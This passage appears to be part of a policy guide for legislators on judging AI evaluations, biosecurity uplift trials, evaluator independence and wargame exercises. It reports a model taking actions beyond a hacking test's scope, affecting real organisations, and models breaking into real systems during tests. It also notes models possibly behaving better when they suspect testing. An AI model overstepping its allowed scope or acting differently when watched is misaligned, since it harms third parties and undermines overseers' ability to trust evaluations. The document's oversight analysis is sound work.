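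If experts overestimate what beginners can do with a model that answers well, legislators who watch a model answer well are likely to do the same. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people using AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Legislators at a demonstration are in much the same position as the internet group, because they have a good view of what the model can say but no experience of relying on it.

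The forecasters revised their views slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A change of that size seems about right for one small trial of one kind of attacker.

### The same generation of models on computer tasks

A second study from February 2026 had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI.

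| | Test tubes, 2023 | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI | Experts | Novices | Novices |
| What they had to produce | A set of ingredients | Working laboratory results | Answers, designs and code |
| Compared with | Nobody | Novices with the internet | Novices with the internet |
| Result | Nothing assembled | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% | 4.16 times more accurate with AI |

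The computer study also has weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and another 47 did the longer programming tasks. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The researchers came mostly from Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Even so, an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers probably made it smaller by giving the novices the key scientific paper on one of the longest tasks, so the internet group did not have to find it.

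Both studies used models from about the same period, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI cannot account for much of the difference, and the tasks are a more likely explanation. A model can answer a question about a procedure without help, and in the computer study the models working alone often beat the novices using them. In a laboratory, somebody has to carry out the procedure and notice when it is going wrong. For this reason, Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the two estimates directly.

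The box of test tubes demonstrated what information a model can provide, so it was closer to the computer study than to the laboratory trial. Later evidence has supported Casagrande on that point, but the evidence on whether beginners can use that information in a laboratory is much weaker.

### Why the trial does not clear today's models

Hong and colleagues tested the models of mid-2025, and METR counts four new leading models released during the trial's eight weeks alone. Whether better models would change the result depends on why the novices failed. Better advice could help a lot if the advice they got was wrong, but it may not help much if they lacked skills that can be learned only by practice.

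Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. In the example they highlight, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right, so at least one of the trial's barriers has probably become lower since. Hong and colleagues had also noticed wrong recommendations on the DNA task. In 2023, Casagrande told senators that, unless somebody prevented it, the next year's models would no longer make errors often enough to spoil a multi-step scientific plan. On this evidence his prediction was too early, though he may have been right about the direction.

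Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. OpenAI's latest evidence comes from a test without human participants. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, covers 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. It reports improvements from one OpenAI model to the next, along with remaining weaknesses. Beginners struggle to read messy results, so the improvement is relevant, but the controlled trial is a good reason not to assume that higher scores will make beginners more successful.

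The forecasters expected only a small change. They predicted that 7 percent of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They may have overcorrected, having just been surprised by a low number.

The trial also tested only novices. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in the METR article that the trial did not test whether AI helps teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to score. The novices may not have got the most out of the models either. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied, and get past safeguards that the researchers had switched off.

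In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a series of private meetings on biological risk between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen government agencies. The officials had no published laboratory trial of current models to check what they heard against. Producing one would be slow but not especially expensive. Righetti says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he proposes running one about every six months.

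### Who paid for the trial

The AI industry paid for part of the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group run by Chris Meserole, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding the study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation also gave a grant. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the trial's advisory board, whose members included Meserole. The board advised on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues thank staff from six AI companies for help with design and operations, and declare no competing interests.

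According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. Registration and blind scoring would also have made it hard to skew the result once the trial had begun. Any industry influence more likely came through the choice of participants, tasks and models. But a funder hoping for a reassuring answer would have had little reason to welcome this design, because the researchers chose the number of participants expecting AI to more than double the success rate.

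## Judging how independent an evaluation is

The biology trial received industry funding, but its funders had little control over it. Britain's AISI is publicly funded but could test only the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied. Because an evaluator can be independent in some respects and not others, an official who hears that a test was "independent" should ask in what way.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) defines independence mainly in terms of money. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. That is sensible, but a company can still decide what an evaluator sees even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

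### What to check

Payment is the easiest thing to check, and it matters most when the evaluator hopes for another contract. Unpaid evaluators can need a company's goodwill as much as a contractor does if the company can deny them access next time.

Who chooses the tests can affect an evaluation's independence more than who pays for it, as the example of the prosecutor and the judge showed. OpenAI describes its outside laboratory work as open-ended testing in which teams apply their own methods. But a team that chooses its methods may still have no say over which model it examines.

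An evaluator's access includes the time it has to test a model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

An evaluator's right to publish and the vendor's right to redact should be checked separately. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves the vendor to judge what is relevant. An evaluator that publishes its own report is more independent, even if the company can remove passages, as long as the evaluator may tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and whether it mattered.

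| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Access | Who controls publication | Does the evaluator need the vendor's goodwill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's rule bars financial dependence; it supplies equipment and offices | METR | Close to an employee's | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | Yes, to keep its access |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Varies; Transluce takes no payment | The assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information | Yes, to keep or widen access |
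| UK AISI | British government | AISI | What companies agree to provide | AISI | Yes, for unreleased models |
| CAISI, the US government's testing centre | US government | CAISI | What companies agree to provide | CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department | Yes, for unreleased models |
| Paid contractor | The vendor | Often the vendor | Set by contract | Often the vendor | Yes, for the next contract |

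Every evaluator in the table needs something from the vendor. The two government bodies do not need its money, and AISI has published findings a vendor would not welcome. In August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. That made AISI's report awkward for AISI as well as the vendor, and so more believable.

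Governments have their own interests. CAISI's leaders answer to an administration with its own AI policy, so a change in leadership is a good time to ask whether CAISI's testing terms have changed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported a leadership change there in April 2026.

Contractors can also weaken a test by making mistakes. Claude broke into real companies' systems in four incidents that Anthropic traced to test environments built by one evaluation partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic missed one incident in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, so preparing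 for outside review exposed the gap before METR had written anything.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower publication rights.

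The comparison with banks is generous to Anthropic in one respect, because Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the terms were published, and added that METR was too small for the job and too close to the people it would be checking. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

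These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, because it has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic. Social ties might still soften its judgement in ways that nobody could detect from the published text, so a second evaluator without those ties would help.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower arrangement. The terms differ between the four organisations, which is easy to miss from the announcement alone.

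- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).
- **METR** is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
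- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is mildly reassuring, but an official should not count Goodfire's work as an audit when its main readers are the people whose models it examines.

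Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's conditions. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The absence of a public warning about them is therefore not evidence either way about their safety, since the public would see no results even if Transluce found something alarming. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a legislator could ask that committee what it received.

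Apollo's terms make OpenAI's silence easier to interpret. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers then know that the information exists and that OpenAI chose not to confirm it, which is one of the things they need to know before drawing conclusions from silence.

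Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". He may have a grievance, but Transluce, which has none, also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

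### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on the models it had by mid-July. One section covers misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

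Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

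The most useful part of METR's review is the reason the risk is low, which an official would have missed by noting only that "METR agrees the risk is low." If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because models are weak, the conclusion could be wrong by the next release. In November METR estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, so a conclusion that depends on limited ability needs checking often.

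The reviewers read an unpublished version of the report, and examples in it led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot check those examples, but the claim still deserves a good deal of weight because Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and it let this criticism stand without redactions. A favourable finding published under the same terms would deserve less weight, since readers could not know whether Anthropic had blocked less favourable ones.

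METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and called the work "relatively lightweight". The review came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, so a reader could easily assume that it drew on that access, but METR had taken on the work earlier. A reviewer who works from a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but has little chance of finding facts the company left out.

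Two weeks later METR published work based on much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removal and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

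The deeper access gave METR a firmer basis for its conclusions but left others with less evidence for checking them. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways. A committee that has to act on such a conclusion could ask to see the unredacted version in confidence, with its own adviser.

### What independent tests can miss

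A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but warned that such suspicions might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. METR also found minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally.

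Independent evaluators may also have to rely partly on the vendor when their tests become too easy. In June METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not use the results to put an upper limit on the model's ability (METR, 2026). It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, the vendor. METR has since built harder tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still report that abilities are getting harder to measure.

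These weaknesses can skew results in different directions. Short access and easy tests tend to make a model look less capable than it is, and a model that notices it is being tested may look better behaved. Tests without defenders, such as AISI's hacking tests, make an attack look easier. An official can often work out whether a test is likely to overstate or understate the risk, even when nobody can say by how much.

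Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Financial auditors can check accounts against agreed rules, but AI evaluators often have to decide what would count as evidence, so two honest evaluators could disagree. Officials therefore need to see the reasoning as well as the verdict.

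### Whether a vendor's own staff can get more out of a model

Vendors sometimes reply that their own staff are better placed to find out what a model can do. This is often true, because they know how they trained it, can give it better tools, and can keep trying for months. METR's experience with o3 supports this, as does the difference the added toolkit made in the Equifax demonstration.

A model's failure in an outside test is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability, but that is not a reason for officials to rely on the vendor instead. Vendor staff who can draw out more of a model's ability can also choose not to, and a company that wants to reassure legislators has little reason to try hard.

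An evaluation can combine the vendor's knowledge with an outside body's. The vendor's engineers could prepare the model as well as they can, and the outside body could then choose secret tasks, run them and score the results. When the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, the official should also ask how much time and money the vendor spent trying to get it to do so.

### What laws and codes require

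Most of the access described above is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves each company to decide what that work involves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was amended to bring it close to California's law and also relies mainly on disclosure. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

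Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, as well as running their own tests. The code allows exceptions, including for a model shown to be as safe as one already assessed and for a company that has searched for a suitable evaluator without success. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide such models whether or not they sign, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

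The American rules may change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Dario Amodei replied to critics that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Legislators weighing a federal bill can compare its wording on outside evaluation with the state provisions it would replace.

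### Proposals for graded audits and protected testing

Because "audit" can mean anything from reading a report to working inside a company for months, some researchers want to grade audits by how much assurance they give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels, rising from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. On such a scale, METR's October review would rank low and its November assessment higher. The AI Evaluator Forum has a simpler standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

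Other proposals would make evaluators less dependent on a vendor's goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. More people could then check the claims in a demonstration without an invitation. A company could reasonably object that criminals would pose as researchers, so the rules would have to define good faith and limit what testers may do with a dangerous result. Protected testing would also reach only the models that outsiders can use, so officials would still depend on testers chosen by the company for models it keeps to itself.

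## Examining a tabletop exercise

Nobody can repeat a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, the way researchers can repeat a test of an AI model. The participants' conclusions depend heavily on who was in the room and what the organisers told them, so an official judging the result has to find out how the organisers set up the exercise.

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge from a game "indicative", meaning that a game can point to possibilities and likely causes and effects but cannot predict what will happen. Rubel, who then headed the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, also warned that amateurs and "con artists" could run expensive games that looked successful but were worthless, because the field had no agreed way to tell such games from good ones.

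An organiser can get a particular result without lying. Suppose a company that sells AI monitoring software to hospitals runs an exercise for health officials.

| Step | A truthful choice that favours the company |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Ask which AI tools hospitals need, not whether they need any |
| Scenario | Describe an attack that moves too fast for human staff |
| Players | Invite security chiefs who already want bigger budgets |
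| Injects | Have the attack spread whatever the players do |
| Adjudication | Rule that monitoring software catches intruders and alert staff do not |
| Discussion afterwards | Begin with "Which tools would have helped?" |
| After-action report | Write that participants agreed on the need for better tools |

Every sentence in that report could be accurate.

### Purpose

Elizabeth Bartels, who has designed policy games at the research organisation RAND, sorts them into four types by purpose: exploring how a problem works, comparing what players do under different conditions, looking for new ideas, and evaluating a plan. A game designed for one purpose makes poor evidence for a question that belongs to another. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, she tells decision-makers that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study and focused ones more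 specific hypotheses, both of which still need testing.

The Army held its April 2026 exercise to find ideas. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, said the participants were there to identify "existing AI-driven capabilities" that would help defenders. Fourteen technology executives could discuss that for half a day without considering whether the tools worked well enough to buy. The Army had also already made its main decision, since an earlier exercise with about 15 chief executives had launched a programme to adopt AI quickly.

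Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, left the event with 19 takeaways, and the U.S. Army says none was about a specific product. That is mildly reassuring, although a company that sells AI defences gains when the Army decides to buy more of them, even if no one names its product. The Army planned to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Those trials could supply the evidence that the exercise could not, if the Army compares the tools with what it already has and reports the failures.

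Sponsors often have an answer in mind before an exercise is designed. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) recommends that designers first ask sponsors what they want, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they are due to leave their post. He finds that asking why they don't already have it brings out hidden agendas and earlier failures. An official invited to an exercise can ask the sponsor the same question.

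### Scenario and players

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study for the US Navy of how wargames fail, includes among the failures a scenario that leaves out realistic options for no good reason. In the Army's scenario, an enemy used AI to attack continuously and adapt faster than human defenders could respond. Players who accept that premise can no longer suggest hiring more human defenders. Such attacks may well be coming, but the need for AI defences was part of the scenario from the start. The players also discussed old and mismatched networks, which the Army could partly fix without AI.

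The choice of players matters at least as much. An essay by Rubel, reprinted in the Navy study, describes sponsors who settle the plans in advance and then hand-pick the participants and moderators for a discussion of those plans.

Inviting the same people to several exercises can make their repeated views look like independent findings. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a conclusion more weight the more often it came up in different games. But organisers kept inviting the same senior experts, who kept making the same points. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palo Alto Networks took part in both the first federal AI exercise in 2024 and the Army's in 2026. If both groups recommended closer work with industry, their recommendations would not be independent.

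An audience can change how people play, especially if it includes their superiors or the press. Organisers of the July 2026 game for House members asked reporters to leave so that members could speak candidly. That probably helped the discussion, but the public had to rely on what participants chose to say afterwards.

### Injects

Suppose the players in the hospital exercise disconnect the network in the first hour, and the next inject is that the attack has spread anyway. The report can truthfully record that participants failed to contain the attack, but this failure is evidence about the script, because no group of players could have contained it.

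Larger games have a similar weakness. In his essay, Rubel explains that directors with a fixed number of days often skip forward in time to reach the next phase, which means assuming decisions the players never made. The game then becomes partly a story that the umpires tell. Rubel thought that report writers rarely, if ever, admitted this.

### Adjudication

Rubel distinguishes two ways of adjudicating the players' moves. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and tables determine each result. Under free adjudication, umpires use their judgement. If they know the game has to reach a certain point by the next morning, they can choose plausible results that will get it there. Rubel thinks such a game can still reveal defects in a plan, but cannot show "who would win".

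Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, goes further, arguing that adjudicators are dominant players rather than impartial controllers. He also argues that the usual methods break down on new problems with little experience or data to draw on. A crisis caused by advanced AI would be such a problem.

Fixed rules can also contain hidden assumptions. In a student game that Rubel helped run, the computer simulation gave American tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night. A programmer had entered the figure years earlier, before night-vision equipment came into use. The staff discovered it only because players kept complaining about their results.

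In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much adjudication can affect outcomes. He took 378 player actions from nine games refereed by AI, kept every dice roll the same and changed only how the referee set the number needed to succeed. Running the same AI judge a second time changed 14 to 16 percent of outcomes when the judge could set that number freely, and 3 to 6 percent when it could only adjust a figure from the rulebook.

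A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight, so a reader comparing totals would have missed most of the reversals. One published finding from the exercise rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often it appeared. Human umpires may be more or less consistent, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were right. But he belongs to the Long Game Project, which published the exercise, and had little to gain from showing that its findings were fragile.

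### The discussion and the report

Weuve and colleagues cite Downes-Martin's estimate that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless somebody records it at once. Whoever leads the discussion in an exercise therefore has a large influence on what gets recorded.

The written account can go wrong even if the notes are good. A quick summary of first impressions may become the only analysis anyone does. Sponsors may reject conclusions they dislike. Or the report may say that the game "validated the concept", which Weuve and colleagues regard as a bad conclusion because games raise issues rather than settle them.

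Rubel's essay suggests checking whether a report describes what happened in the game or only what the participants said. If it contains only what they said, the event was a discussion, which wargamers call a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table"). Many tabletop exercises are discussions by design, so writers should not report that one "demonstrated" anything.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

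In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, the most elaborate wargame in its history, to test new ways of fighting that relied on superior information. The exercise lasted three weeks, involved 13,500 people and cost $250 million, according to an Army Times report reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *An autopsy of the 2002 Millennium Challenge war games* (2008). The general in charge had publicly committed himself to its importance before play began. A declassified memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), records that he told reporters on 18 July that the exercise was "the key to military transformation".

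Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, called Red. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the American side, Blue, could not intercept them. When Blue demanded his surrender, he used small boats to locate its fleet and then fired enough cruise missiles to overwhelm its defences. He sank sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers stopped the game, "refloated" the fleet and resumed play. Van Riper said they then ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars, which exposed them to attack, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He stepped down as commander in protest, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, and complained that the game was "almost entirely scripted". In reply, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, accepted that the organisers had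 constrained Van Riper in places so that other parts of the exercise could go ahead.

Refloating the fleet was reasonable. Thousands of people had gathered for three weeks of work, and General Peter Pace, then the second most senior officer in the US military, argued that ending the game so early would have wasted the rest of it. A blog post that sets out the organisers' side, *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), adds that the fleet was mostly defenceless and somewhere it would not normally have been. The sinking was therefore good evidence of a weakness worth studying, though it did little to show that a real fleet would have been sunk.

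The more serious fault was in the reporting. A spokesman for the command said that the game had properly validated all the major concepts it tested, and that recommendations on doctrine, training and procurement would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But once the organisers had taken away Red's best moves, Blue would probably have won whether or not the concepts were any good, so its win was weak evidence for them, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

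Rubel makes a similar distinction about the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. The umpires brought a sunken Japanese carrier back into play. Rubel defends this decision, which historians have often cited as a sign of arrogance, because the bombers had hit the carrier only through a very lucky roll of the dice. He is more troubled that the planners changed nothing, not even to search the area more thoroughly, after somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet. American carriers did ambush the fleet, and Japan lost the battle.

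### When a premise comes back as a finding

Rubel describes two hypothetical games that each end with several ships of the same type sunk. In one, the umpires worked out carefully whether the ships would survive. In the other, they sank ships on purpose because the game was about how commanders pass on reports. Combining the two results to show that this type of ship is vulnerable would count the second game's deliberate sinkings as evidence.

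The same mistake is easy to make with the wargame that House members played in July 2026. CSIS's *Congressional Wargame on AI-Enabled Cyber Threats to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the host's advance description, gave the subject as the implications of China "obtaining Mythos-level artificial intelligence capabilities". This premise assumes that Mythos is very dangerous and that China will soon have something similar. The first claim came from Anthropic, and independent tests have confirmed it only in part. On the second, Representative Michael McCaul told the players that China was "three to five months behind us", but the published accounts give no source for the figure.

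After the game, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted McCaul as saying that China "is no longer months behind us in AI development" and that the United States should now gain a decisive lead. The game cannot have given him grounds for saying so, though he may have had other good reasons. CSIS could have written the same attacks on ports and railways whether China was three months behind or three years, so members could not have learned how far behind it was by playing through them.

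Suppose a member thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will have Mythos-level AI within months, then hears a company briefing with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises the probability to 43 percent. The member then plays a game based on the briefing, finds it alarming, and treats it as new evidence of the same strength, which raises the probability to 69 percent. Counting a press release about the game in the same way would raise it to 87 percent. The probability should have stayed at 43 percent, because the game and the press release only repeat the evidence from the briefing.

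The scenario also assumed the date of the crisis. In the summer of 2027, China would surround Taiwan with a military exercise, cutting the island off without declaring a blockade. DiMolfetta notes that American intelligence agencies had judged earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. The scenario does not contradict that judgment, because it left China's intentions unclear, but a member who came away expecting a crisis that summer would have based that expectation on the script.

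The computer opponent's behavior calls for similar caution. CSIS trained an AI agent on public documents about American and Chinese cyber strategy and on academic research. The agent may play well, but its information about Beijing comes only from those sources. If it behaves as experts expect China to behave, that does not confirm the experts' view.

Members could still have learned a lot about their own side. They had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that own them, and to judge whether moving American forces would deter China or make things worse. An honest finding from such a game would be conditional: if China had this ability and attacked the railways, these players would have protected the ports first, for these reasons. The committee's account includes several of McCaul's conclusions but none of the players' decisions.

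CSIS's notice says that "general support to CSIS" paid for the event. General support is money given to the whole organisation, so the notice does not name a sponsor for this game or rule out donors with an interest in it. CSIS publishes its donors' names, and they have long included defence contractors, technology companies and governments. An official should check the list for AI companies and Taiwan, since both have a stake in how Congress sees this scenario. A donation from either would be a reason to ask who had read the scenario before the members did, though it would not show that anyone had influenced the game.

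### The companies' private rehearsals

AI companies also run exercises that legislators never see. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI said it works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable.

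The rehearsals are weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming, because companies often prepare for disasters they do not expect. Industry insiders made a stronger claim when they told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Anyone will be able to check that forecast by October 2027.

Legislators may hear the conclusions of these exercises without knowing where they came from. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that executives want to shape the laws that leaders turn to after a first disaster. The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down and would run into trouble, because an ageing Congress might be out of its depth, the economy depends on building AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download capable open models. These assumptions may be correct, but they suit companies that do not want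 to be shut down. If a company tells a committee that its exercises showed a pause would fail, members should ask whether that was a result of the exercises or an assumption built into them.

A company that runs a private exercise to prepare for a real crisis has little reason to flatter itself, so its unedited after-action report could be more informative than any event it stages for visitors. A committee could ask to read such a report in confidence.

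### What exercises do well

Exercises are good at finding problems that people can verify afterwards. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not come after a disaster unless the agency formally requested it. Another game revealed that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. The first finding can be checked against the rules and the second against the budget, so neither depends much on whether the scenario was realistic.

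The federal exercise at Microsoft's offices in June 2024 produced a finding of this kind. More than 50 specialists spent four hours on an attack involving an AI system, though CISA did not disclose the details of the scenario. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the exercise helped his agency work out whom to contact at the companies when something went wrong, and helped the companies do the same, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Identifying missing contacts is useful even if every company taking part has something to sell.

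The exercise is much weaker evidence about policy. CISA was already planning its playbook for sharing information about AI incidents, so the exercise could improve the playbook but could hardly show that none was needed. Several of the 13 companies CISA named as participants sell security for AI systems. CISA planned to bring in firms that build AI into critical infrastructure for the second exercise, which Scale AI hosted. The playbook, published in January 2025, relies on companies sharing information voluntarily. Everyone at the exercise had chosen to come, so it could not show what a company would do if it preferred to keep an incident quiet, which a legislator would need to know when deciding whether to make reporting compulsory.

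Someone also has to fix the gaps found in an exercise. Peter Perla, who co-wrote the Navy study, notes that a wargame the Federal Emergency Management Agency held in July 2004 apparently did little to improve its response to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

### Questions for the organiser

- What did the sponsor want to find out, and what result would have disappointed it?
- Who paid for the exercise, and who funds the organisation that ran it?
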